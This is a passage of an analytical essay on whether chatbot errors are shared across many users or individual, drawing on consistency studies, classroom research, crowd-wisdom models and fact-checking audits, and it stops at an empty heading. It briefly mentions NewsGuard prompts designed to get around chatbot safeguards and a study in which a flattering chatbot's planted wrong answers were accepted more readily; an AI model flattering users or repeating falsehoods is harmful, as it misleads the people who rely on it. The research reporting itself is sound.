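Newer chatbots look much steadier. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, asked these two models 15 questions about bird flu, thirty times in the original wording and thirty times in each of five rewordings. The answers had an average similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were right. The similarity measure may also miss contradictions, because it compares the overall meaning of two texts. Two long answers about cooked poultry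 could score as very similar even if only one called it safe.

GPT-5 appeared more consistent across rewordings of a question than across repeated answers to the same wording. This is probably an artefact of the method, because Dalla Pria and colleagues averaged the thirty answers to each rewording before comparing the rewordings, which removes most of the random variation.

Political judgments are similarly stable. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports how often a chatbot scored a president's action positively in one run and negatively in another on the same day. The rate was less than 1 percent for Claude models and almost 4 percent for Gemini. Two different models disagreed in this way about 4 percent of the time, so asking Gemini again was nearly as likely to produce a contradiction as asking a different model. Answers varied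 more from day to day, most likely because the researchers changed the order of the items.

A model's mistakes may also depend on whether users believe the claim they ask about. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four chat assistants about 100 dubious claims, posing both as a fact-checker and as someone who believed the claim. Some assistants gave the believer slightly worse sources. With GPT-4o, for example, 2.7 percent of the believer's sources had low credibility, compared with 1.8 percent of the fact-checker's. The topic made a bigger difference, with GPT-4o's rate ranging from 1.3 percent on health to 4.6 percent on the war in Ukraine. But Vykopal and colleagues rated the sources, not the truth of the answers, so the believer might still have received more false answers.

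In everyday use, people ask in their own words. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used data from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who each wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to every question. Some of the questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. GPT-4.1 counted as confidently wrong for a participant when at least 80 percent of that participant's samples agreed and at most 30 percent were right. On 50 percent of the GPQA questions, this happened for at least one participant, and on 28 percent it happened for every participant who asked.

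So when one participant got a confident wrong answer, more often than not everyone else who asked the same question got one too. This evidence is limited because typically only two or three people asked each question, they may have shared code, and a few of the official answers may be wrong. The order of the options also affected the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56 percent of questions. Users who ask a question without listing options might therefore see more variation.

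### Detecting errors by asking again

Semantic entropy, the measure behind Farquhar and colleagues' error detector, turns variation between repeated answers into a warning. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" count as one answer. It then calculates

H = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀

where p꜀ is the share of answers in group c. The result is zero if all the answers mean the same and rises as they scatter. In the three-question example, it is 1.63 for the church, 0.61 for the capital and zero for the letters. But it would also be zero for a question that the chatbot always answered correctly.

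The letter mistake is a self-consistent error, the kind that semantic entropy misses. Other detectors also do worse on such errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal signals of a Llama model as it answered science questions. The detector scored 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.79 on self-consistent ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Adding a second model's signals raised the score on self-consistent errors to 0.87. Users can't see these signals and have to rely on the answers.

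Agreement between a model's repeated answers to a hard question can be poor evidence that the answer is correct. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time, according to Ding. For GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model given the same questions, the figure was 36 percent. The larger model's answers agreed more often but were no more accurate.

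### Whether better models repeat their mistakes more

Tan and colleagues, who found self-consistent errors about as common in larger models as in smaller ones, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The default for both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash is 1.0, so ordinary users might meet fewer such errors. Results from Pinhanez and colleagues at a temperature of 1.0 point in the same direction:

| Model | Wrong, with the same answer at least 9 times in 10 | Wrong, with varying answers |
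|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 10% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16% | 4% |

The two large models made fewer errors in total than the small one, but a larger number of consistent errors. At a temperature of 0.3, however, the small model had the highest rate of consistent errors, at 22 percent. The evidence that consistent errors make up a larger share of a large model's mistakes is therefore stronger than the evidence that large models make more of them.

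*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) asked two versions of ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from business research was true, repeating each question ten times in identical words. GPT-3.5, tested in 2024, gave a mixture of right and wrong answers for 19.8 percent of the hypotheses, and GPT-5 mini, tested in 2025, did so for 13.2 percent. Both versions were wrong all ten times on 13.9 percent of the hypotheses. These repeated errors made up about 59 percent of GPT-3.5's wrong answers and about 70 percent of GPT-5 mini's.

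Ten repeats can't prove that a model is always wrong. A model with a 10 percent chance of answering correctly each time would still get all ten wrong 35 percent of the time. But GPT-5 mini clearly had a systematic fault. It usually answered "true", and it was right about only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the original studies had not supported. A tendency to agree can also produce shared errors, because everyone who asks about the same false statement is likely to be told that it is true.

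Models of different sizes and generations differ in many ways, so these comparisons can't show what makes errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated one possible cause by switching step-by-step reasoning on and off in the same model. The experiment used two sizes of the open model Qwen3 and five sets of questions, with eight answers to each question. If n of the answers are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong answers coincide is

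C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

With very many samples, C would be about 3 percent for the church and 100 percent for the capital. In Althoubi's experiment, reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. C also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems on which both versions made at least two errors, so the loss of easier problems does not fully explain the increase.

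Reasoning also made the models err much less often. Of the 500 problems, the smaller model got 117 wrong at least twice in eight tries without reasoning, but only 25 with it. A user of the reasoning version is therefore less likely to be misled, but two misled users are more likely to have the same wrong answer.

Hägele and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since variance made up a larger share of error when their models reasoned for longer. However, they compared longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, rather than with no reasoning at all. Both results could be true if some reasoning makes a model's answers more consistent and very long reasoning makes them more varied again. Althoubi cites an experiment in which forcing models to reason past the point where they would normally stop made their answers more varied. The Qwen3 models are also small by late-2026 standards, so the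 leading models may behave differently.

### Which questions produce which errors

Errors vary most when there are many possible wrong answers and none is much more plausible than the others. Two wrong answers to the same question from the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning matched 26 percent of the time on AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 77 percent of the time on GPQA, which has three wrong options per question. Ding also found that confident errors on AIME were often spread across different numbers.

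Lists can vary even more. Search Engine Land reported on a test in which 600 volunteers ran the same 12 prompts almost 3,000 times in total, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI to recommend brands or products. The chatbots almost never gave the same list twice. Different recommendations aren't necessarily wrong, but if the book titles or court cases a chatbot invents vary in the same way, each user may get different ones. Errors about obscure figures and references, like those about birthdays, should therefore be mostly individual, especially when few people ask about them. Mistakes that start from a user's own history or false premise are also often individual.

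Users are more likely to get the same wrong answer when a question has only a few possible answers, or when something biases the model towards one wrong answer. That could be a popular misconception, a tendency to answer "true", a weakness in counting letters or a misleading page at the top of the search results. Asking the question again often exposes errors that vary from user to user, but it tends to miss the ones that mislead the most people.

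Errors that come from stored memory are an exception. If a chatbot has saved a user's false belief, she may get the same wrong answer every time she asks, even though her friend's account gives the right one. She could find the mistake by comparing answers with her friend, but probably not by asking again.

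## Whether classrooms and crowds expose errors by comparing answers

Friends compare chatbot answers only by chance, but teachers routinely compare their pupils' answers, and many also have pupils debate them. Something similar happens when somebody combines a crowd's estimates. Most research on classrooms and crowds concerns mistakes people made without AI, so applying it to chatbots requires some care.

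### Teachers who know the usual wrong answer

A teacher can prepare for a mistake that many students make. Researchers have helped by writing concept inventories, multiple-choice tests whose wrong options are false beliefs that students often hold. The well-known Force Concept Inventory covers basic ideas about motion and forces. A teacher can see from the results which false beliefs are common in the class, as well as how many questions each student got right.

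*Understanding Misconceptions*, an article by Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert for the American Federation of Teachers, describes their study of whether it helps pupils if the teacher knows what they are likely to get wrong. Sadler, Sonnert and colleagues, who published the study in 2013, gave the same 20 science questions to 181 middle-school teachers and 9,556 of their pupils, and tested the pupils again during and at the end of the school year. They also asked the teachers to predict which wrong answer pupils would choose most often.

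Two of their sample questions show that pupils may share one wrong answer or split among several. One asks what happened to the wax of a candle that has burned down. The wax turned into invisible gases, but most pupils thought it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. The other asks what happens to mercury when a scientist heats it into a gas. It remains mercury, but pupils who didn't know this were divided among four wrong answers.

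| | Candle | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who chose the right answer | 17% | 38% |
| Pupils who chose the most popular wrong answer | 59% | 26% |
| Chance that two pupils who are both wrong chose the same answer | 53% | 29% |

Sadler and Sonnert call a misconception strong if at least half of the pupils who get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Twelve of the 20 questions had one. Teachers answered these twelve correctly 82.5 percent of the time but could name the most common wrong answer only 42.7 percent of the time. When teachers got a question wrong, most chose the same wrong answer as their pupils.

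On the questions with a strong misconception, pupils gained little if their teacher knew only the right answer, and more if the teacher also knew the popular wrong one. On the other eight questions, pupils made large gains even if their teacher knew only the right answer. Chen, Sonnert and colleagues found a similar pattern in high-school biology (*The impact of high school life science teachers' subject matter knowledge*, 2020). Teachers' knowledge of the usual wrong answer helped most when that answer was much more popular than the others.

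Neither result comes from an experiment, and teachers who know their pupils' misconceptions may simply be better teachers. But general teaching skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Sadler and Sonnert found that a teacher's knowledge of one concept, such as electrical circuits, did little for pupils' learning about another, such as chemical reactions. About a quarter of pupils did badly on four simple reading and mathematics questions in the same test, and these pupils made no significant progress on strong misconceptions whatever their teacher knew. Some of them may not have been trying.

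A list of mistakes chatbots often make could help teachers in the same way. It would work only for shared errors, since nobody can list in advance the book titles a chatbot will invent for each pupil. Existing inventories should cover inherited misconceptions better than model-made errors, because their authors collected mistakes people make. A new inventory for model-made errors would go out of date whenever developers changed their models.

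### Pupils with their own faulty procedures

Other mistakes are made by only one pupil. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who followed a consistent but wrong procedure for addition, though his teacher believed for much of the school year that his arithmetic mistakes were random. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. To add 2975 and 1828, he added 5 + 8 = 13 and wrote 1, then 7 + 2 = 9 and wrote 9, then 9 + 8 = 17 and wrote 1, then 2 + 1 = 3 and wrote 3. His answer was 3191 instead of 4803.

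This sum came from a word problem about a family's car journey. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that the boy had trouble with word problems too. He also made the same mistake in multiplication.

Comparing the student's answers with a classmate's would have shown at once that something was wrong, but not what the error was. Asking him the same question again wouldn't have helped, because he would have given the same answer, as would a chatbot that has stored one user's false belief.

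Diagnosing such a pupil is hard because many faults are possible. For the subtraction 15300 − 9522, Brown and colleagues list more than twenty wrong answers that simple faults would produce. A pupil who always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger gets 14222, for example. Two faults can also produce the same wrong answer, and a pupil with a fault can get a problem right by luck.

To give teachers practice, Brown and colleagues wrote a computer game called BUGGY, which simulates a pupil with a hidden fault. Players set the pupil problems until they think they have found the fault, then predict its answers to five new problems. In one recorded game, the players tried only problems that resembled the first example, a poor strategy because it can miss what the fault does elsewhere. Orey and Burton (1992) report in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that computer programs written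 to automate the diagnosis failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

A teacher can deal with the candle misconception in one lesson for the whole class, but has to diagnose each pupil separately if thirty pupils all have different faults. Some faulty procedures are common, though, such as subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, and a teacher who knows about one can look for it in everybody's work.

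### Peer instruction

Students can also correct each other. In peer instruction, which the physicist Eric Mazur developed at Harvard, the instructor asks a conceptual question and students answer it individually. They then spend two to four minutes trying to convince their neighbours, answer again, and hear the instructor's explanation.

Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, report on ten years of teaching physics this way. They measured learning with the Force Concept Inventory, using the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved:

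gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

The gain was 0.25 in 1990, when the course still used traditional lectures, and 0.49 in 1991, the first year of peer instruction. By 1997 it had reached 0.74, but the instructors had also changed the textbook, the reading assignments and the discussion sections.

Discussion among students substantially increased the number of right answers when 35 to 70 percent of them were right to begin with, and the improvement was largest when about half were. Students rarely changed from a right answer to a wrong one. In one semester, they did so 6 percent of the time.

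Simple probability explains part of this. If a share w of the class is wrong and students form groups of four at random, the chance that at least one member of a group has the right answer is

1 − w⁴

A group contains both right and wrong answers, and so has something to argue about, with probability 1 − w⁴ − (1 − w)⁴.

| Share of class that is wrong | Someone in the group is right | Group has both right and wrong answers |
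|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 99.9% | 19% |
| 30% | 99% | 75% |
| 50% | 94% | 88% |
| 65% | 82% | 81% |
| 95% | 19% | 19% |

When half the class is wrong, almost every group includes someone who can correct the others, but when 95 percent are wrong, about four groups in five don't. A class could reach 95 percent if everyone prepared with the same chatbot and it gave nearly all of them the same false answer.

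It also matters whether the wrong answers match. If 95 percent of the class believes the same wrong answer, 81 percent of groups will agree on it unanimously. If the same 95 percent are spread evenly over nineteen different wrong answers, only about one group in 8,000 will agree on a wrong answer. The right answer is still missing from 81 percent of groups, but their members can see that they disagree and look it up or ask the teacher.

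A common rule for teachers makes the same distinction. *Ten quick tips for creating an effective lesson* recommends small-group discussion when a class gives a mix of right and wrong answers. If everyone gives the same wrong answer, the teacher should address that misconception directly.

### Groups in which nobody is right

The calculation assumes that a group needs a member who already knows the answer, which may be too pessimistic. Smith (2009), in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions*, reports an experiment in a university genetics course. Students answered a question, discussed it, answered it again, and then answered a second question about the same concept on their own. They understood more after a discussion even when nobody in their group had been right at first. The experiment involved 350 students and 16 pairs of questions, with groups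 of about three, according to Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73*, a summary for schoolteachers.

Among students who answered the first question wrong both before and after discussing it, 44 percent got the second question right, which is better than guessing. Some of them may have already known the concept and misread the first question. But the result suggests that students can work out an answer together instead of only picking it up from a neighbour who knows it.

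*Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* reports an experiment that randomly assigned students to discuss a question with a partner or explain their answer to themselves. Students who started out wrong corrected themselves most often if their partner was right. Those whose partner was also wrong did about as well as students who worked alone. When nobody in a group was right, much of the gain may therefore have come from having to explain one's reasoning rather than from hearing a different answer.

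Reasoning helps with some AI errors more than with others. Students who disagree about the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" can count them, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday by discussing it. Discussing factual questions can even do harm. Koriat (2015) found in *When two heads are better than one and when they can be worse* that if most people choose the wrong answer to a question about facts or perception, discussing it in pairs makes more of them choose that answer and makes them more confident in it.

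Showing students what their classmates think can also push them towards the majority. *Does Displaying the Class Results Affect Student Discussion during Peer Instruction?* reports a test with 629 biology students. Before discussing the question, some classes saw a bar graph of everyone's first answers and others didn't. Among students whose first answer was not the most common one, 49 percent of those who saw the graph switched to the most common answer, compared with 33 percent of those who didn't.

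The majority was right on all but one of the 15 questions in the analysis, so following it usually led to the right answer. On the remaining question, more students switched from the right answer to the popular wrong one if they had seen the graph, but only five students were involved. If the graph has a similar effect on other questions, showing students how many of them agree will spread a shared error further.

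An instructor who knows the answer therefore helps most when few students know it. In *Combining Peer Discussion with Instructor Explanation Increases Student Learning* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2011), students learned substantially more from discussion followed by the instructor's explanation than from either alone.

### Page's diversity prediction theorem

When people estimate a number, somebody can average their answers instead of having them argue. Scott Page's book *The Difference* (2007) explains the benefit with what Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

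crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

The crowd's error is the distance between the average estimate and the truth. Diversity is the average squared distance between individual estimates and their average. The theorem rearranges the equation for bias and noise, since the crowd's error is the bias and diversity is the noise squared. It holds for any set of numbers, whether or not people made their estimates independently.

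Suppose 100 people attended a meeting, and four other people estimate the attendance at 60, 90, 110 and 120. Their average is 95. A chatbot says 90, which is as close to the truth as the best of the four estimates. The table shows what happens if the four ignore the chatbot, if each moves their estimate halfway to the chatbot's, and if they all adopt its answer.

| | Own estimates | Halfway to the chatbot | Chatbot's answer |
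|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual squared error | 550 | 187.5 | 100 |
| Diversity | 525 | 131.25 | 0 |
| Crowd's squared error | 25 | 56.25 | 100 |

As in the earlier example of majority voting, relying on the chatbot makes the four people's individual estimates more accurate on average but their combined estimate less accurate. It also removes a warning for anyone who polls them afterwards, because estimates from 60 to 120 would suggest that nobody really knows, whereas four answers of 90 look like solid evidence.

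The theorem doesn't imply that a crowd should seek diversity for its own sake. If a fifth person guessed 1,000, diversity would rise greatly, but the average individual error would rise even more, so the crowd's estimate would be much worse.

### When influence helps a crowd

People in a crowd also influence each other. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the population density of Switzerland. The students answered each question five times, and in some conditions they could see other people's estimates between rounds. Seeing those estimates made the students' answers more alike and the students more confident, but the crowd as a whole did not become more accurate.

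Page's theorem implies that if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen by as much as diversity did. So the students may have gained individually from seeing other people's estimates. But as the range of estimates narrowed, the truth tended to end up near its edge, so an outsider who relied on that range would have had a worse idea of where the truth lay.

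Influence can also improve a crowd's estimate. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, arranged people in networks where each person saw the estimates of a few others. In networks where no one was more central than anyone else, the average estimate became more accurate, even though the estimates grew more alike. People whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less, so the average moved towards those estimates. In the meeting example, if the person who guessed 60 moves halfway to the group's average and the others keep their guesses, the average rises from 95 to 99.4.

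In networks where everyone could see one central person, the average instead moved towards that person's estimate, and the crowd's error became more likely to grow. A popular chatbot has a similar position, since millions of people consult it but don't see one another's answers. If its answer is on the same side of the crowd's average as the truth, it will usually pull the average closer to the truth, but if it is on the other side, as in the example, it pulls the average away.

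The comparison with chatbots is limited because the central person in these experiments was an ordinary participant, while a chatbot often knows much more than its users. Users also ask chatbots questions that don't have numerical answers, such as what the capital of Australia is, and people's answers to those questions can't be averaged.

### Whether forecasters absorbed the models' errors

A crowd loses diversity only if its members follow the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro's study of forecasting errors, checked whether forecasters on the site Metaculus were doing so. It cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, well below those between the models' errors. If forecasters had begun to copy the models, their errors should have become more like the models'.

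Spiro first used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each one, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 1, 2022 with its first forecast after February 1, 2023. On average, the community's forecasts moved slightly toward the models' forecasts.

But this could have an innocent explanation. Suppose the community put the chance of an event at 40 percent, the models put it at 60 percent, and the event later happened. Forecasters who moved from 40 to 45 percent may have followed a model, or they may have read the news. Spiro separated the two with the regression

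Δ = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D

where Δ is the change in the community's forecast, R is the distance from its first forecast to the actual outcome, and D is the distance from its first forecast to the models' forecast. If forecasters had copied the models, β₂ should be above zero even after allowing for R.

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, which means that a gap of 10 percentage points between the community and the models would have moved the community about a quarter of a point towards the models. The estimate was not statistically different from zero, and the plausible range ran from a quarter of a point away from the models to three quarters of a point towards them. Spiro calculates that the test had only about 23 percent power, so a study of this size would miss a true effect as large as the estimate more than three times out of four.

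The timing weakens the test further. The second forecast came only a few months after ChatGPT appeared, when few forecasters can have relied on it heavily. Spiro also took the models' forecasts from three newer models, none of which existed in February 2023, so forecasters who had copied the ChatGPT of that time might have moved in another direction. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The result is therefore very weak evidence about ordinary users in 2026.

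In another test, Spiro compared how much humans and models overestimated the chance of "yes" in five subject areas. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the human and model overestimates correlated at 0.87 across the areas. In technology, both were about 25 percentage points too high. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models inherited existing human biases and did not make human forecasters more like them.

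The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on only five subject areas, and the change in correlation was not statistically significant. Only eight of the later questions were about technology. The comparison may also be flawed, because Spiro lists a single model bias for each area, which seems to cover both periods, and 199 of the 259 questions came from the earlier one. If few of the earlier technology events happened, humans and models would both appear to have overestimated them, whether or not they shared a way of thinking. The earlier human errors would then resemble the models' errors more than the later human errors did, simply because the earlier human errors and the models' errors concern mostly the same events.

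### Whether people check at all

Unlike students in peer instruction, chatbot users can choose not to compare answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how often people check a chatbot that sometimes gives planted wrong answers. They gave 199 adults six multiple-choice questions, each shown next to a chatbot's answer. For every participant, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. Everyone who got a wrong answer to a particular question got the same one. For example, when the question was which South American country has the greatest variety of plants after Brazil, the wrong answer was always Venezuela instead of Colombia.

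Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether someone checked depended mostly on the person and hardly on the question. People who trusted chatbots were less likely to consult other sources. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, as far as the experiment could detect.

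The planted errors had a large effect despite all this checking. After allowing for differences between questions and people, participants' odds of answering correctly were about eight times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. They were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a friendly chatbot that used emojis and called their question amazing.

Participants who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, possibly because of how Yazan and colleagues chose the planted errors. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so someone who searched the web could easily find the same mistake again. Checking the web might work better for an error that only the chatbot makes.

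People who consulted other AI sources were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that users do this to avoid relying too much on one chatbot. However, those people did no better on questions where they used more AI sources than usual. This suggests that they differed from the other participants in some way, and that the extra sources may not explain their accuracy. When the first chatbot was wrong, the number of AI sources also had no clear effect on accuracy, which isn't surprising because different models often make the same mistake.

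People probably check less in everyday life. The participants earned a little extra for each right answer, had a search button in front of them and knew the researchers were recording their browsing. Many others dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, so those who stayed may not have been typical. The experiment also measured people's immediate answers, not what they remembered or learned.

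Participants could not consult each other, although doing so might have exposed the errors better than the web did. On each question, the chatbot gave about half of them the right answer and the other half a wrong one. If four participants had compared the chatbot's answers, at least one would have had the right answer about 94 percent of the time, and a misled participant would usually have learned that the chatbot had given someone else a different answer. If the chatbot had given all 199 participants the same wrong answer, they would have found no disagreement.

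## Whether fact-checkers and online communities can find and reach the people misled

When a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer, its users can't expose the mistake by comparing answers, so someone else has to find it and tell them. Professional fact-checkers and volunteers on sites such as Wikipedia do this kind of work, but they work mainly with text that anyone can read, and most chatbot answers are private.

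### How fact-checkers choose and match claims

Many fact-checking organisations can't cope with the volume of misinformation online, as Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues (2016) note in *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking*. They therefore have to choose which claims to check, usually by considering how many people a claim has reached, how much harm it could do and whether available evidence can settle it. Suppose two million people have read a false post about a vaccine, and one tenant has received a wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction. If both claims are equally easy to check, the tenant's case deserves priority only if the wrong deadline does the tenant two million times as much harm as the post does each reader.

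After publishing a check, fact-checkers look for repeats of the claim, often with software. The software picks out sentences that make factual claims and turns each one into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then searches a database of checked claims for the closest match. A person or a second program has to confirm the match, because "you can register until October 5" and "you can register until October 19" get almost identical lists. A platform can then label the post or show the correction to people who shared it.

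One check can in this way serve thousands of repeats of a shared error, whereas an individual error has none.

Even shared AI errors fit the method less well than viral posts do. Matching software can't scan private conversations, and a chatbot's answer has no public view count, so fact-checkers have to guess its reach. Surveys don't help much because their results vary widely. In late October 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 8 percent of US voters had used a chatbot to look up election information, according to Wilkins. But *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post investigation by Schaul and Duncan (2026), cites another recent survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI for this. The questions probably differed, but a fact-checker using the second survey would estimate an audience five times as large as one using the first.

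Fact-checkers can't see people's private chats, but they can question the chatbots themselves. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, before and after Full Fact published its checks. Publishing a correction therefore doesn't guarantee that chatbots will pass it on.

### How a hoax spreads and dies out

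Researchers often model a rumour as an infection. In the standard epidemic model, each person is susceptible (hasn't heard the rumour), infected (believes it and passes it on) or recovered (has stopped believing it). Suppose each believer would convince three people if nobody had heard the rumour yet. That number falls roughly in proportion to the share of the population still susceptible, so the rumour shrinks once that share drops below about a third. If fact-checkers warn a little over two thirds of the population in advance, the rumour can't take off, and most of the people they didn't reach are safe too.

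In 2015, Tambuscio and co-authors proposed a model in which corrections spread as well. A person in it is susceptible, a believer or a "fact-checker", which here means anyone who knows the hoax is false and passes on the correction. At each step, a susceptible person becomes a believer with probability

β · B(1 + α) / [B(1 + α) + F(1 − α)]

where B and F are the numbers of believers and fact-checkers among the person's contacts, β is how readily people adopt what they hear, and α is the hoax's credibility, from 0 to 1. The chance of adopting the correction has the same form, with F(1 − α) on top. With three contacts on each side and a credibility of 0.5, the person is three times as likely to adopt the hoax as the correction.

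Believers may also check the hoax, with probability v at each step, and become fact-checkers. Anyone may forget what they heard, with probability f, and become susceptible again. Tambuscio and colleagues report that the hoax disappears completely above a critical rate of checking. For a population that mixes freely, their equations put this rate at

v = 2αf / [(1 − α)(1 − f)]

If people forget 10 percent of the time, a hoax with a credibility of 0.2 dies out once believers check it about 6 percent of the time. The required rate of checking rises to 22 percent at a credibility of 0.5 and 89 percent at 0.8. The spreading rate, β, does not appear in the formula because when people pass things on more readily, the correction spreads faster as well as the hoax.

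The 2016 paper added a gullible group and a sceptical one. When people forgot slowly, keeping the groups apart helped the hoax, because the gullible got most of their corrections from sceptics. When people forgot quickly, separation did not change the total number of believers. These results come from equations and simulations, not from observing a real hoax.

### Errors that come straight from a chatbot

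A chatbot can mislead people who never speak to one another. Let a be the chance that someone who isn't misled picks up a false belief from it in a given week, and g the chance that a misled person learns the truth in a given week. If x is the share of people misled, it changes each week by

a(1 − x) − gx

and it settles where the two terms are equal:

x = a / (a + g)

For illustration, suppose a is 0.1 percent and g is 5 percent. The share of people misled then settles at about 2 percent. If nobody is misled at the start, the share reaches half that level in about 14 weeks. A public correction of a shared error raises g for everyone who holds the false belief, and the table shows the effect in a population of a million.

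| Weekly chance that a misled person learns the truth | Share misled | People misled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | about 19,600 |
| 10% | 1.0% | about 9,900 |
| 20% | 0.5% | about 5,000 |

Now suppose the same 19,600 people each hold a different false belief. Correcting one belief raises g for one person. To match the effect of doubling g for a shared error, fact-checkers would have to find and correct about 9,700 separate errors, then keep correcting new ones as the chatbot produced them.

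Hoaxes are easier to stop than either shared or individual chatbot errors. A hoax spreads from person to person, so it can die out once fact-checkers have warned enough people. Chatbot errors have no such threshold, because warning some users leaves the rest as exposed to the chatbot as before.

A single article also has only a temporary effect. If it reaches half of the misled people and readers then forget about it, the share misled drops from 2 to 1 percent but rises back to 1.5 percent after about 14 weeks, because the chatbot keeps misleading new people. The article may reach fewer than half, because a newspaper can't tell who asked a chatbot a particular question, whereas a platform can show a correction to everyone who shared a false post.

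The formula leaves out conversation between users, and some errors spread both from chatbot to user and from user to user. If someone posts a chatbot's false answer online and others share it, it starts to spread like a hoax, and fact-checkers can then see it.

### What NewsGuard's audits measure

The best-known regular tests of chatbots' false claims come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that NewsGuard's researchers take claims from a catalogue of falsehoods already spreading online and test each chatbot on them with three kinds of prompt. One is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

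NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18 percent of responses in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Part of the increase came from chatbots answering more often, because the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero over the same year. The table's last column counts only the prompts they answered and includes the July 2025 result from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

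| Audit | Repeated a false claim | Gave no answer | False claims among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 35% |

By this measure the rate rose by about a third over the year rather than doubling. It was lower in July 2025 than a year earlier, then jumped 14 points in one month. NewsGuard attributes the rise to web search, because chatbots now draw on a web where propagandists plant false stories. But web search can't easily explain so sudden a jump, and the choice of claims to test may matter more.

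NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a newer figure of more than 28 percent for January 2026. The audit tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims with three prompts per claim, which produced 330 responses, but the 33 responses about each claim are not independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as three independent responses, and the whole audit about as much as 31. The margin of error would then be about 16 percentage points, large enough to account for much of the change between audits.

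The rates also don't measure how often ordinary users are misled. Somebody who tries to trick a chatbot into writing propaganda probably knows that the result is false. More importantly for comparing shared and individual errors, a claim enters the catalogue only after someone has noticed it spreading, so the audits can't count individual errors, or shared errors that a model has made up and nobody has spotted.

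Researchers can avoid relying on the catalogue by writing new questions. Suzgun and colleagues wrote 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reports for the news test described earlier. The best chatbots were right more than 90 percent of the time when they could choose from a list of answers, but their accuracy dropped by 11 to 13 percent when they had to write their own. Researchers can find previously unknown errors this way, but only on the questions they think to ask.

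Chatbots may do comparatively well on known falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots also failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links.

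Fact-checkers may deserve some credit for the chatbots' results. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR about research suggesting that models answer such questions much better when their training data includes fact-checking articles. A published fact-check could therefore help chatbot users who never read it. This would again make shared errors easier to correct, since fact-checkers rarely write about individual ones.

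### Election answers in 2026

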